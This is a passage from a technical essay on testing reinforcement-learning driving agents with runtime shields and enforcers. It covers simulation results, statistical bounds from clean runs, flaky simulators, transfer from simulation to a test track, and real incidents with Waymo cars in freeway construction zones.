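| No collision | 45.4% | 91.8% | 78.5% | 97.4% |
| Safe distance: 10 m lengthwise, 2 m sideways | 6.4% | 49.2% | 41.6% | 70.5% |
| Faster than 20 m/s | 93.4% | 91.4% | 76.9% | 83.0% |
| Slower than 30 m/s | 95.2% | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Acceleration and braking at most 5 m/s² | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

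Without the shield, the base agent avoided a collision in 45.4% of runs but kept the safe distance in only 6.4%. At least 39% of its runs therefore avoided a collision but broke the distance condition. The ten-metre limit is lenient, since a car at 20 m/s covers that distance in half a second.

The perfect scores in the last row are weak evidence about the agents' decisions, because the simulator limits the agents' acceleration and braking to 5 m/s² by default. Vu notes that this check mainly tests whether the software was set up correctly.

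The shield also lowered the base agent's average speed from 23.4 to 21.5 m/s, but the average distance per run rose from 876 to 1,213 metres because fewer runs ended early in a crash.

Vu replayed the recorded traces to find out why the shielded agents still crashed. In almost all the remaining crashes of the higher-penalty agent, the ego vehicle was approaching a slower vehicle and the agent had correctly chosen to brake. But the lowest target speed available to it was 20 m/s, so it ran into any vehicle that stayed ahead of it at a lower speed. Choosing differently between braking and holding speed could not have prevented these crashes.

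Lowering the minimum to 19 m/s caused a different problem, because the ego vehicle sometimes became the slowest on the road and the others drove away from it. Those runs had no collisions, but the ego vehicle had no traffic to follow.

### A fixed distance or the RSS distance

For a second experiment, Vu adjusted the reward for speed and trained new agents that could choose target speeds from 0 to 40 m/s. With no shield, the new base agent completed 93% of its runs without a crash, about twice the share of the first base agent. Much of the danger in the first experiment therefore came from the training set-up.

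The second experiment also compared two shields. The older one used fixed distances, such as the 40 metres needed to accelerate. Michael Leuschel wrote a new one based on the RSS distance, which grows with the ego vehicle's speed. An adversarial agent, rewarded for speed, lane changes and collisions, provided a harder test.

| Agent | Crash-free runs, no shield | Fixed distances | RSS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
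| Base | 93.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Higher penalty | 98.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 0.5% | 23.9% | 98.7% |

For the two ordinary agents, the shields differ by one crash in 1,000 runs, which is too little to rank them. With the adversarial agent, there were 761 crashes under the fixed distances and 13 under the RSS distance. At 40 m/s, a car covers the 40 metres that the fixed-distance rule requires in one second, before the agent can make another decision.

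Vu attributes most of the 13 remaining crashes to the problem noted earlier, that a car at top speed may need more distance to stop than the agent can observe. (The thesis describes the braking distance as less than the perception distance, but the explanation only works the other way round.)

The RSS shield barely reduced the performance of the ordinary agents. With the shield, the base agent's average speed fell from 21.0 to 20.8 m/s, and it travelled slightly farther per run. It spent less time in the right-hand lane, about 46 seconds instead of 51.

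The team also used the traces to correct the shield. They estimated the crash rate, replayed the crashes, changed the formal model and checked that the new version blocked the decisions that had led to the crashes. They then ran new simulations, because a change that prevents one crash can cause others.

### The Bergamo experiment

Bombarda and colleagues, at the University of Bergamo, used the RSS distance in their enforcer, which overwrites the agent's choice if a rule requires another action. They wrote the rules in Asmeta, a language and set of tools for formal models, and tested four versions:

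| Version | Lanes | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| SuperSafe | 1 | Brake if the gap is at or below a worst-case distance, computed for an ego vehicle at top speed and a stationary lead vehicle |
| Slower | 1 | Brake if the gap is at or below the RSS distance for the current speeds |
| Faster | 1 | As Slower, and accelerate if the gap is well above the RSS distance, for example 70% above it |
| KeepRight | 3 | As Faster, but move right whenever the lane to the right is free |

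Suppose both vehicles travel at 15 m/s, with a one-second response and the braking and acceleration limits of the running example. The RSS distance is then 38 metres. Slower brakes at any gap up to that distance, and Faster also accelerates at gaps above about 65 metres. SuperSafe's threshold does not depend on the current speeds. With a top speed of 40 m/s, it would be 261 metres. The agent observes traffic only up to 200 metres away, so SuperSafe would brake whenever a lead vehicle was in view.

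The researchers tested the base and adversarial agents supplied with the ABZ 2025 case study, with and without enforcement, at one and two decisions per second (1 and 2 Hz). They ran each of the 24 resulting configurations 50 times. They also extended the standard 40-second run to 100 seconds because they had noticed that the single-lane base agent drove worse over time.

In the table, the value before each slash is for 1 Hz and the value after it is for 2 Hz. Distances are averages per run, and the last column gives the share of the agent's decisions that the enforcer changed.

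| Agent | Enforcer | Crashes in 50 runs | Distance (km) | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane base | none | 0 / 0 | 0.97 / 0.99 | – |
| | SuperSafe | 0 / 0 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 14.7% / 14.6% |
| | Slower | 0 / 0 | 0.89 / 0.98 | 21.1% / 15.5% |
| | Faster | 0 / 0 | 1.44 / 1.45 | 40.3% / 32.5% |
| Single-lane adversarial | none | 50 / 50 | 0.08 / 0.08 | – |
| | SuperSafe | 0 / 0 | 1.34 / 1.32 | 63.0% / 59.0% |
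| | Slower | 0 / 0 | 1.47 / 1.48 | 51.0% / 50.5% |
| | Faster | 0 / 0 | 1.47 / 1.47 | 51.0% / 50.5% |
| Multi-lane base | none | 4 / 6 | 1.97 / 1.96 | – |
| | KeepRight | 0 / 0 | 2.01 / 2.03 | 48.6% / 46.5% |
| Multi-lane adversarial | none | 50 / 50 | 0.35 / 0.44 | – |
| | KeepRight | 1 / 0 | 1.97 / 2.04 | 50.2% / 48.2% |

In total, the agents crashed 210 times in 400 runs without the enforcer and once in 800 runs with it. However, 200 of the 210 crashes came from the adversarial agents, which crashed in every run without the enforcer. The other ten came from the multi-lane base agent, in 100 runs. The single-lane base agent never crashed, so its runs can't show whether the enforcer makes it safer.

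Enforcement still had an impressive effect on the adversarial agents, which were trained to crash. In a single lane, they crashed after an average of 80 metres without enforcement and completed all 300 runs with it. The enforcer therefore did not depend on the agents' good behaviour to prevent crashes.

### Safety bought by standing still

Under SuperSafe, the most cautious rule, the single-lane base agent drove an average of 0.08 km in 100 seconds, down from 0.97 km, so the car was stationary or nearly so for most of the run.

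At the start of the run, SuperSafe makes the ego vehicle brake, and the lead vehicle pulls away until the agent can no longer observe it. The enforcer is inactive when the observation contains no lead vehicle, so the agent regains control. But with no vehicle ahead, this agent slows down until the car stops. SuperSafe has no rule against stopping, so the car stays where it is.

A parked car satisfies every rule about safe following, so this combination would look as good as any other in a report that listed only crashes and violations.

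The unenforced base agent had a milder form of the same fault, averaging under 10 m/s (about 35 km/h). Faster made the car accelerate while the lead vehicle was still in view, which raised the distance by almost half, to 1.44 km.

With the enforcer Slower, the adversarial agent travelled 1.47 km and the base agent 0.89 km. Slower can reduce a car's speed but not raise it, so how far the car travels depends on the agent, and the adversarial agent always tries to go faster. The adversarial agent travelled almost the same distance under Slower and Faster, probably because the car was following the lead vehicle in a lane where it could not overtake.

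A post-condition on progress would detect the stationary car. For example, it could require the ego vehicle to exceed some minimum speed within ten seconds whenever the road ahead is clear. Testers would have to check it together with the gap condition, since each is easy to satisfy alone.

The RSS shield tested by Vu barely slowed the car. Differences in the setup may explain the contrast, since Vu's agents had three lanes, different training and a rule that used current speeds. How much enforcement slows a car depends on the combination of rule, agent and traffic, so testers have to measure it again when any of these changes.

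### What the intervention rate measures

The adversarial agents have a higher share of changed decisions, which Bombarda and colleagues attribute to their more dangerous choices. But the share also depends on the rule and on what happens after an intervention, so a higher share doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous agent.

For the single-lane base agent at 1 Hz, the intervention rate was 14.7% with SuperSafe and 21.1% with Slower, although SuperSafe is much stricter. SuperSafe intervened about 15 times in 100 decisions and then no longer needed to, because the lead vehicle had gone. With Faster, the rate rose to 40.3% because that version also overrides the agent when it is too slow. The rate counts orders to accelerate and orders to brake equally, so it doesn't measure how often the agent made dangerous decisions.

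The adversarial agent always tries to accelerate, so Faster never has to make it do so, and the enforcer intervenes as often as it does under Slower. It changed 51 of 100 decisions at 1 Hz and 101 of 200 at 2 Hz in every run. This would fit a car that alternates between accelerating, as the agent chooses, and braking, as the enforcer orders. Such a drive would be safe but unpleasant, and none of the recorded measures covers comfort.

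For the base agent, the rates under Slower and Faster were lower at 2 Hz. The shorter response time reduces the RSS distance, from 119.9 to 96.3 metres in the running example, so the enforcer needs to change fewer decisions.

In the multi-lane task at 1 Hz, the rule for keeping right unexpectedly reduced the average distance the base agent drove in the right-hand lane, from 1.79 km without the enforcer to 1.34 km with it. The agent's training had already rewarded it for keeping right, whereas the enforcer orders a move to the right only when it observes no vehicle ahead in that lane. At 2 Hz, the average fell from 1.58 to 1.49 km, a difference too small to mean much given how widely the runs varied. The adversarial agent, which had not been rewarded for keeping right, went from 0.09 km without the enforcer to more than 0.8 km with it at both frequencies.

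### The one enforced crash

The researchers traced the only crash under enforcement, described earlier, to the limit of four observed vehicles. The ego vehicle observed the vehicle ahead in its lane only when it overtook one of those four. By then the gap was too short for an enforcer that could act only once a second.

More frequent decisions should help because they let the enforcer brake sooner once the vehicle appears. But the 100 crash-free runs at 2 Hz are weak evidence for this. If the true crash rate had stayed at one in 50, there would be a 13% chance of no crashes in 100 runs. At 2 Hz, the observation can also still omit the vehicle in the ego vehicle's lane. Without the enforcer, doubling the frequency did not reduce crashes.

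### What the model checker proved

Before the simulations, Bombarda and colleagues used the model checker nuXmv to verify the enforcement rules. It could not prove the properties when they wrote them in temporal logic, so they restated them as invariants. It then proved three for the version called Faster:

```
gap ≤ RSS distance                     →  next output: SLOWER
gap > RSS distance × go-fast factor    →  next output: FASTER
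gap between these two limits           →  next output: the agent's own action
```

These are contracts for the enforcer, with the gap in the pre-condition and the output in the post-condition. They nearly restate the rules, but proving them is useful because Asmeta runs rules in parallel, and two badly written rules could set conflicting outputs in the same cycle. The proof excludes this for every gap, including gaps that never occurred in simulation. The enforcer runs the Asmeta model itself during the drive, which avoids mistakes in translating the verified rules into another language.

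The proof covers only the program's output, not the motion of the cars. The invariants would hold even if the brakes did nothing or the program calculated the gap wrongly. In highway-env, the output "slower" only lowers a target speed, so the car may not slow down at once. A proof that the cars never collide has to include their motion, as the KeYmaera X proof by Prebet and colleagues does.

The first invariant is also false for the KeepRight version, where a short gap leads to braking only if the lane to the right is occupied. If that lane is free, the enforcer orders a lane change instead. The observation covers only vehicles in front, so a lane can count as free even when a vehicle is alongside or approaching from behind.

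The absence of crashes, by contrast, is an empirical result from 800 runs with particular agents in the simulator's own traffic, where lead vehicles seldom brake hard.

### Checking each action one cycle ahead

Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in Autonomous Driving Through Online Model Checking*, applied another shield to the same case study. In each control cycle, the agent ranks its possible actions. The shield copies the current positions and speeds into a formal model and selects the highest-ranked action to check. A model checker then searches for a way that action could break the safety rule before the next cycle. If it finds one, the shield checks the next-ranked action. Searching only one cycle ahead keeps the calculation short enough to run during the drive.

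Their safety rule is that the time to collision must never fall below two seconds. Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, estimates how long the vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed. The threshold comes from a Japanese safety standard and United Nations guidelines on collision warnings, which treat two seconds as the limit for emergency action.

Tran and colleagues report that the shield prevented collisions on one-lane and three-lane roads with only minor losses in efficiency. The choice of rule still matters, because time to collision does not account for how hard the lead vehicle might brake. The table continues the running example, starting from a gap of 100 metres. The agent holds its speed for one second and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops.

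| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Time to collision (s) | Surplus over the recoverable gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 26.6 |
| 1 | 91.0 | 7.0 | −3.4 |
| 2 | 76.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 |
| 3 | 57.0 | 2.7 | −3.4 |
| 4 | 37.1 | 2.1 | −3.4 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 1.5 | −3.4 |

The recoverable-state check fails after one second, but time to collision doesn't fall below two seconds until the five-second mark, about two seconds before the impact. Even looking one cycle ahead, the shield would let the agent hold its speed again at the one-second mark, because time to collision would still be 3.5 seconds a cycle later.

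The rule is adequate when the ego vehicle has much stronger brakes or when lead vehicles brake gently. Lead vehicles usually do brake gently in highway-env, so ordinary test runs would rarely expose the difference. The rule is weakest when both vehicles travel at the same speed, because the closing speed is then zero and a gap of 5 metres at 30 m/s passes.

### Comparing normal and disturbed drives

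The shields and enforcers described so far respond to what the agent observes. Betancourt and Castiglioni studied what happens when conditions differ from those the designer expected. They modelled their agent and the vehicles around it in Stark, a tool for analysing systems under uncertainty.

Stark uses Robustness Temporal Logic, introduced in *RobTL* (2022). The tool simulates a system many times with and without a perturbation, then measures how far apart the two sets of behaviour are over a limited period. A formula sets the maximum distance allowed. For instance, a tester could add an error of up to 5 metres to the measured gap and require the share of drives with an unsafe gap to rise by no more than one percentage point.

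Such a requirement concerns a whole set of drives, so no single trace can satisfy or break it. The answer is a statistical estimate that applies only to the perturbations the tester described. The method would suit the faults behind the remaining crashes in the Bergamo and Düsseldorf experiments, where the agent lacked data on a vehicle ahead. Betancourt and Castiglioni also discuss applying Stark, with a related logic called DisTL, to agents trained by reinforcement learning.

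### False positions in a platoon

FORESEEN, an Italian research project coordinated by the University of Pisa, measured in detail the effect of attacks that can corrupt the position, speed and acceleration a car reports. It simulated a platoon, a convoy whose vehicles exchange data so they can follow each other closely. The platoon had a leader and two followers, car 1 and car 2.

FORESEEN's *Deliverable D5.1* (2026) defines the conditions using labels, such as "low" or "critically low", that a program assigns to each measured gap. The basic distance property forbids a gap from staying low or critically low for two seconds, and the strict property forbids it from staying critically low for that long. The two-second allowance keeps brief, harmless dips from counting as violations.

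The monitor evaluates each property on two measurements of the gap. One comes from the GPS positions that the cars report, which the platoon's controller also uses. The other comes from radar, which the attacks do not affect. The table gives the results from FORESEEN's *Deliverable D5.2* (2026). The first number is the percentage of drives that satisfied the basic property, and the second is the percentage that satisfied the strict one.

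| Attack on sensors | Car 1, GPS | Car 1, radar | Car 2, GPS | Car 2, radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 / 99 | 60 / 99 | 60 / 100 | 60 / 100 |
| Car 1, slow drift | 0 / 8 | 63 / 100 | 59 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Car 1, rapid noise | 57 / 100 | 42 / 100 | 58 / 100 | 67 / 100 |
| Car 1, both | 0 / 8 | 63 / 100 | 60 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Leader, slow drift | 44 / 95 | 0 / 0 | 55 / 99 | 55 / 99 |
| Leader, rapid noise | 23 / 66 | 36 / 73 | 31 / 85 | 31 / 85 |
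| Leader, both | 26 / 69 | 0 / 0 | 31 / 89 | 31 / 89 |

(In its tables of attacked drives, FORESEEN prints the strict property's name on both sets of rows, but their order and values indicate that the first set belongs to the basic property.)

When car 1's reported position drifted slowly, car 2 was in danger. Its radar recorded a critically low gap in every drive, but its GPS gap satisfied both properties about as often as in drives without an attack. Car 2's controller was probably keeping the correct distance from car 1's false reported position. The same happened to car 1 when the leader's reported position drifted. A monitor that receives only the controller's own data would have passed many of these drives, which is a strong reason to evaluate the conditions on an independent measurement as well.

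One attack on the actuators, which carry out the controller's commands, added a constant amount to car 1's acceleration. In every drive with this attack, car 1 violated a property that forbids accelerating hard when the gap is low, compared with 34% of drives without an attack.

The basic property also failed in 38 of the 96 drives without an attack. If the property is used as a safety check, these failures may mean that the platoon follows too closely or that the threshold for "low" is too strict. If it is used to detect attacks, they are false alarms. FORESEEN still ranks the radar version for car 1 as the best detector overall, because it caught 74% of attacks and only 4.6% of its alarms were false.

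That percentage is low because the test set had 1,056 drives with an attack and only 96 without, which left few opportunities for false alarms. If the two kinds of drive were equally common, about 35% of the alarms would be false. If one drive in 100 were under attack, about 98% would be false. The strict property caught only 51% of attacks but gave one false alarm in the 96 normal drives, so it is the better choice where attacks are rare.

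Five other properties never failed in the 1,152 drives, with or without an attack. Four combined a low gap with a requirement that the gap be opening, and the fifth required a long sequence of low gap, hard acceleration and opening gap. Each described a violation so specific that it never occurred, so passing these checks gave no information about a drive.

All these figures are for dry roads. On simulated snow, the platoon had collisions even without an attack, so FORESEEN excluded snow and ice from the analysis. The platoon remained stable on wet roads, but the project recommends generating new traces for them and deriving new thresholds from those traces.

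## What does a run without violations establish?

A single violation refutes the claim that an agent always meets a condition in a given simulator, if the monitor is correct and the assumptions held. A run without violations can't establish that claim, because it doesn't test the other possible runs. Suppose the lead vehicle can brake, hold its speed or accelerate in each second of a 40-second run. From one starting position, it has 3⁴⁰ possible drives, or about 12 billion billion. Simulating them all at a million per second would take about 385,000 years.

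Clean runs can establish a claim about a short list of cases. If a repeatable simulator offers only 200 combinations of starting gap and lead-vehicle manoeuvre, one clean run of each shows that the agent meets the condition in all 200. A single clean run also shows that the condition can be met in that situation, which is useful when testers suspect that a rule is impossible to satisfy. Neither result covers other combinations or what happens after a run ends. For instance, one agent in the Bergamo experiment drove worse over time.

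Schwammberger and colleagues describe simulation as sampling a space of parameters, whereas a proof covers the whole space for one property. They also distinguish two meanings of "corroborate". In everyday use, evidence corroborates a claim if the two are consistent. The philosopher Karl Popper used the word more strictly, for a claim that someone has tried and failed to refute. If the lead vehicle never brakes hard, a thousand runs without violations are consistent with the claim that the agent responds well in an emergency, but they don't test that claim.

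### How many clean runs are enough?

Clean runs can give a statistical upper limit on how often the agent fails. If the probability of a violation in one run is p, then n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails in 10% of runs would complete 50 clean runs only about once in 200 attempts, so 50 clean runs are strong evidence against a failure rate that high. They can't rule out a 2% failure rate, because an agent with that rate would complete 50 clean runs 36% of the time.

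The 95% upper bound is the failure probability at which a completely clean result would have only a 5% chance:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05    →    p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)    ≈    3/n
```

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure probability | Simulated driving, at 40 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 33 minutes |
| 100 | 3.0% | 67 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 11 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 111 hours |
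| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 33,000 hours |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such test campaigns would finish without a violation. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe.

A low failure probability per run can be misleading when runs are short. After 1,000 runs of 40 seconds each without violations, the agent could still fail in one run out of 334, or once in less than four hours of driving.

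Each configuration without a crash in the Bergamo experiment had 50 runs, so the 95% upper confidence bound on its crash rate is 5.8%. For the configuration with one crash in 50 runs, the bound is 9.1%. Pooling all 800 enforced runs would lower the bound to about 0.6%, but that bound would apply only to an even mixture of the agents, rules and decision rates tested, and no single car would have that mixture.

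Long campaigns are practical only in fast simulators. Bombarda and colleagues' slowest configuration took about 20 seconds of computing per run, so three million runs would take almost two years on the same computer. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared fast driving simulators with detailed ones. Its highway tests in the detailed simulator BeamNG.tech averaged 320 seconds each, so three million would take 30 years.

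### Which runs count towards n?

The number n should include only runs in which the rule's pre-condition held. In the earlier light-traffic example, the lead vehicle braked hard in only eight of 1,000 runs. Even if the agent had responded correctly in all eight, the upper bound on its failure rate in such runs would be 31%.

The 0.30% bound for 1,000 clean runs would still be a correct limit on how often runs in this light traffic contain a violation. That rate may be low only because hard braking is rare there. If the same agent moved to traffic in which 40% of runs include hard braking, about 12% of runs could contain violations without contradicting either bound. To lower the bound for runs with hard braking to 0.30%, the team would need 1,000 such runs without a violation, which would take about 125,000 runs in the light traffic.

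The runs also have to be independent, and several common practices break this requirement:

- A team repeats the same scenario with the same random seed (the number that fixes a simulator's random choices). If the simulator is repeatable, 1,000 such runs contain as much information as one.
- A team counts control cycles instead of runs. The 40 cycles in a 40-second run share one agent, one lead vehicle and one developing situation, so they are not 40 separate tests.
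- A team uses a search that chooses each run in the light of earlier ones. If a determined search finds nothing, that supports the agent in Popper's sense, but the formula does not apply to it.
- A team corrects the agent until it passes a fixed set of tests, then counts those tests as evidence. The corrections may work only for that set, so the team needs new runs for the estimate.

Even with independent runs, the bound applies only to the traffic distribution the team sampled. The result can change considerably with the lead vehicle's behaviour, as it did when Chou and colleagues tested the Comma AI software, so a bound from one kind of traffic can be badly wrong for another. More runs from the same distribution do not fix this. Ten million runs in highway-env's default traffic, where lead vehicles seldom brake hard, would give a very precise estimate of the agent's performance in that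 traffic only.

### Tests that do not repeat

In many simulators, two runs with the same starting conditions can have different outcomes, although the calculation so far assumes they cannot. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version of the software.

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) studied this problem in CARLA in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*. They found that one-third of the driving scenarios were potentially flaky, according to the summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). The causes were unintended randomness in the simulator, including bugs and effects of the rendering engine, which draws the images for the car's cameras. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports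 flaky results in only 1% to 5% of its tests, which the researchers discarded. The exact figure depended on how they defined a failure. The share evidently varies with the simulator, the software and the definition of failure, so a team has to measure it for its own set-up.

Some of the variation comes from the driving software and its connection to the simulator. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that results differed across 30 repeats of one simulation with identical settings, even without simulated sensor noise. One cause was that the programs exchanged messages without waiting for each other, so changes in computing time altered when data arrived. The other was a solver in the motion controller that did not always return the same answer.

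Small differences in timing matter most near a threshold. At 30 m/s, a car travels 2 metres further if its reaction is delayed by 1/15 of a second. That can turn a pass into a violation when the gap exceeds the threshold by only 1 metre, but not when it exceeds it by 20 metres.

When results are flaky, a single violation is much stronger evidence than a single pass. One violation in 20 identical runs disproves the claim that the agent always obeys the rule. But if a scenario leads to a violation in 20% of its repeats, a single run has an 80% chance of passing, and five runs have a 33% chance of all passing. The team needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, investigated whether machine learning can identify flaky tests with fewer repeats.

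Highway-env avoids one of these causes because the agents in the ABZ 2025 case study receive positions and speeds rather than rendered camera images. Testers can check for the others by running a few scenarios several times and comparing the traces.

### From the simulator to the road

Repeatable simulation results may still not hold for real cars. Schwammberger and colleagues warn that an inaccurate simulator may lead testers to conclude that a property holds when it does not.

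In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests on a track to check whether the results carried over. They used a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an old version of Baidu's driving software, and built a digital copy of part of the GoMentum Station test site in California. In the test, the car turned right while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The safety condition required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian.

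The researchers ran 1,294 simulations with different timings for the pedestrian, and 2% violated the condition. They selected two of the unsafe cases and five safe ones, then ran each several times on the track with a dummy pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Track runs that violated the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe | 5 | 15 | 1 |

The simulator was useful for finding unsafe runs. Five of the eight runs chosen because of a simulated violation were also unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. The car kept its distance in the other three, so a violation in simulation does not prove that the real car will fail.

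Safe results carried over from simulation to the track in 14 of 15 runs. This is encouraging but imprecise, since the upper bound on the failure rate would be 28% even if the runs were independent. In the one exception, the car passed 1.94 metres from the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Another case that the researchers had classed as robustly safe came closer in simulation, at 5.45 metres, but stayed safe in all three of its track runs. The margin in a single simulated run was therefore a poor guide to which case would fail.

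Some of the difference came from the track equipment, since a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To remove this effect, Fremont and colleagues took the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. They measured the worst deviation between paths in position or time. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, and from each other by about 1 to 4. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

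The size of the discrepancy between the simulation and the road determines how much surplus beyond the required gap a simulated pass needs. If the real gap can be 5 metres shorter than the simulated one, a drive whose smallest surplus was 2 metres may correspond to a violation on the road. A speed error adds to the discrepancy because it changes both vehicles' stopping distances.

Apollo hit the pedestrian dummy because it had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. An agent that receives exact positions from highway-env can't make that mistake, so no number of runs without violations there can show how it would perform with real sensors.

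The comparison dates from 2020 and used a single type of scenario and software that was already a year old. Transfer to real roads is still a research problem. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers on agents trained or tested in CARLA and lists both transfer and safety guarantees among the open challenges.

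In a newer study, Sorokin and colleagues compared simulators with each other, not with real roads. They ran 592 scenarios in both a simulator that takes little compute and a more detailed one. The first kind gives the driving software exact positions and moves vehicles by simple equations, as highway-env does. The second kind models physics more fully, and one such simulator, CARLA, also provided simulated lidar readings. The verdicts from the two simulators matched in 78.5% of scenarios for the driving software Autoware Mini and in 62.3% for the motion planner FrenetiX.

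Those percentages overstate how well the simpler simulators found failures, because most agreements were passes. Both the simpler and the detailed simulator reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. When they disagreed, the simpler simulator usually reported a pass and the detailed one a failure.

In the scenario where a slower car cut in ahead of the ego vehicle, a search that used only the simple simulator ran 3,675 tests over six campaigns and found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. Six campaigns in the detailed simulator found 772 failures in 1,920 tests. A failure meant a time to collision below half a second, so these were serious cases. Both searches looked for danger, so the 40% failure rate can't be applied to ordinary traffic. The comparison does show that thousands of tests in a simple simulator can miss a problem that is easy to find in a more detailed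 one.

Sorokin and colleagues also trained a program to predict when the two simulators would agree, so that they could run those scenarios in the one that needs less computation. They later took a sample of the scenarios that had passed in that simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% failed in an emergency-braking test with a pedestrian and 16% failed in the FrenetiX highway test. Passes therefore needed checking even when the program had predicted agreement.

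### Closed freeway lanes

A correct check run in an accurate simulator can still leave out the hazard that matters. Waymo's robotaxis provided an example. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions.

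A following-distance rule would not have captured the danger here, which was to construction workers the rule does not cover. A car alone in a closed lane has no lead vehicle, so the rule's trigger is false and the monitor records nothing. According to Waymo's statement, the requirement that no collision occurs was also met.

The ABZ 2025 specification would not have caught it either. A lane closure breaks its assumption that the number of lanes stays constant, so a monitor should give no verdict on the agent. Highway-env's ordinary motorway traffic has no cones or workers for the agent to avoid, so this situation never arises there.

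An earlier recall suggests that rules can also conflict. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July, covers incidents in April and May. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. According to the report, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The report doesn't specify those hazards, but if one was a slow vehicle ahead, a rule about gaps would have favoured moving into the closed lane.

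To check for this hazard, testers would need a rule such as "no part of the car crosses a line of cones", a simulator that contains cones, and a priority order for when the rule conflicts with keeping a gap. Someone also has to think of the hazard first. Road incidents are one source of such rules, and searching for violations can't replace them, because it can detect only breaches of rules the team has already written.

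A written rule and a software update may still not solve the problem. All of Waymo's cars capable of driverless operation had received the update for the earlier recall by 29 June, more than four months before the closure on Route 101. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company filed a new recall for closed lanes in November and was still working on the remedy. Waymo also maintains that its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. A low injury rate is compatible with failures at closed lanes, because the rate is an average over all driving and closed lanes are rare.

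### The case for looking for violations

Defenders of runtime checks can accept these limits and still argue that the method is worthwhile. The checks are mainly useful for finding violations, and a violation doesn't depend on a confidence level or a traffic distribution. The team has a trace of the speeds, the gap and the agent's action, which an engineer can replay to find the cause. Vu used this approach to discover why some shielded agents still crashed.

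Violations are also quick to find in simulation. By choosing between simulators, Sorokin and colleagues found a failure every 0.86 minutes on average in the cut-in test and every 8.3 minutes with FrenetiX. On the track, Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up one scenario, then another half day for around 25 runs. They used simulation to choose which cases to run on the track. Only about one simulated case in 50 was unsafe, so a day of track runs chosen at random might have included no unsafe cases.

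A saved violation can become a regression test, which a team repeats after every software change to check that an old fault has not returned. For car-following, the team stores the starting gap, both speeds and the lead vehicle's braking, then requires the state to remain recoverable. The test is useful without a proof or an estimate of real traffic, but a pass shows only that the new version handles this situation, which an earlier version did not.

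*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) points out that regression testing depends on repeatable simulation. If the old agent failed in 20% of repeats, one run without a violation is poor evidence that the new agent is fixed. The team should record how often the violation occurred and use that rate to decide how many times to repeat the test.

The number of violations is a less useful result, because many of them can share one cause. In the emergency-braking test, Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures and measured how many of the groups each method reached. A method that used predictions to skip some simulations found an average of 164 failures per campaign, but they covered only 11% of the groups. Running every test in the detailed simulator found fewer failures, 76, but they covered 60% of the groups.

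This defence is convincing for finding and fixing faults, but not for approving an agent for the road. Approval requires knowing how often the agent fails in situations that nobody selected.

### Wording the claim

"The agent passed 20,000 simulated drives" leaves out almost everything a reader needs in order to judge it. The following invented example describes the same campaign more precisely:

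The team tested version 4.2 of the agent in single-lane highway-env traffic, with one decision per second and 40 seconds per run. It drew starting gaps, speeds and lead-vehicle braking independently from the published ranges, with braking of up to 8 m/s², and started every run in a recoverable state. In 3,100 of the 20,000 runs, all assumptions held and the gap became too short for the agent to hold its speed. The other 16,900 runs did not test the rule. The state stayed recoverable throughout all 3,100 runs. The monitor checked this 15 times a second, using the simulator's own positions and a guaranteed braking rate of 4 m/s². For runs of this kind, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a violation is 0.1%. Repeating 100 of the runs gave identical traces. The tests did not include cut-ins, sensor errors, wet roads, closed lanes or a real vehicle.

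The reader can use each detail to work out when the result stops applying. If the team retrains the agent, the 3,100 runs apply only to the older version and the count restarts from zero. If the car's brakes can guarantee only 3 m/s², the team can recalculate the condition from the stored traces and may find violations in some runs that previously had none.

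## What does formal verification add, and where does it stop?

Unlike a set of simulated runs, a proof can cover every drive that a mathematical model allows, including ones nobody would think to run. But the model may leave out something that the real car, or even the simulator, does.

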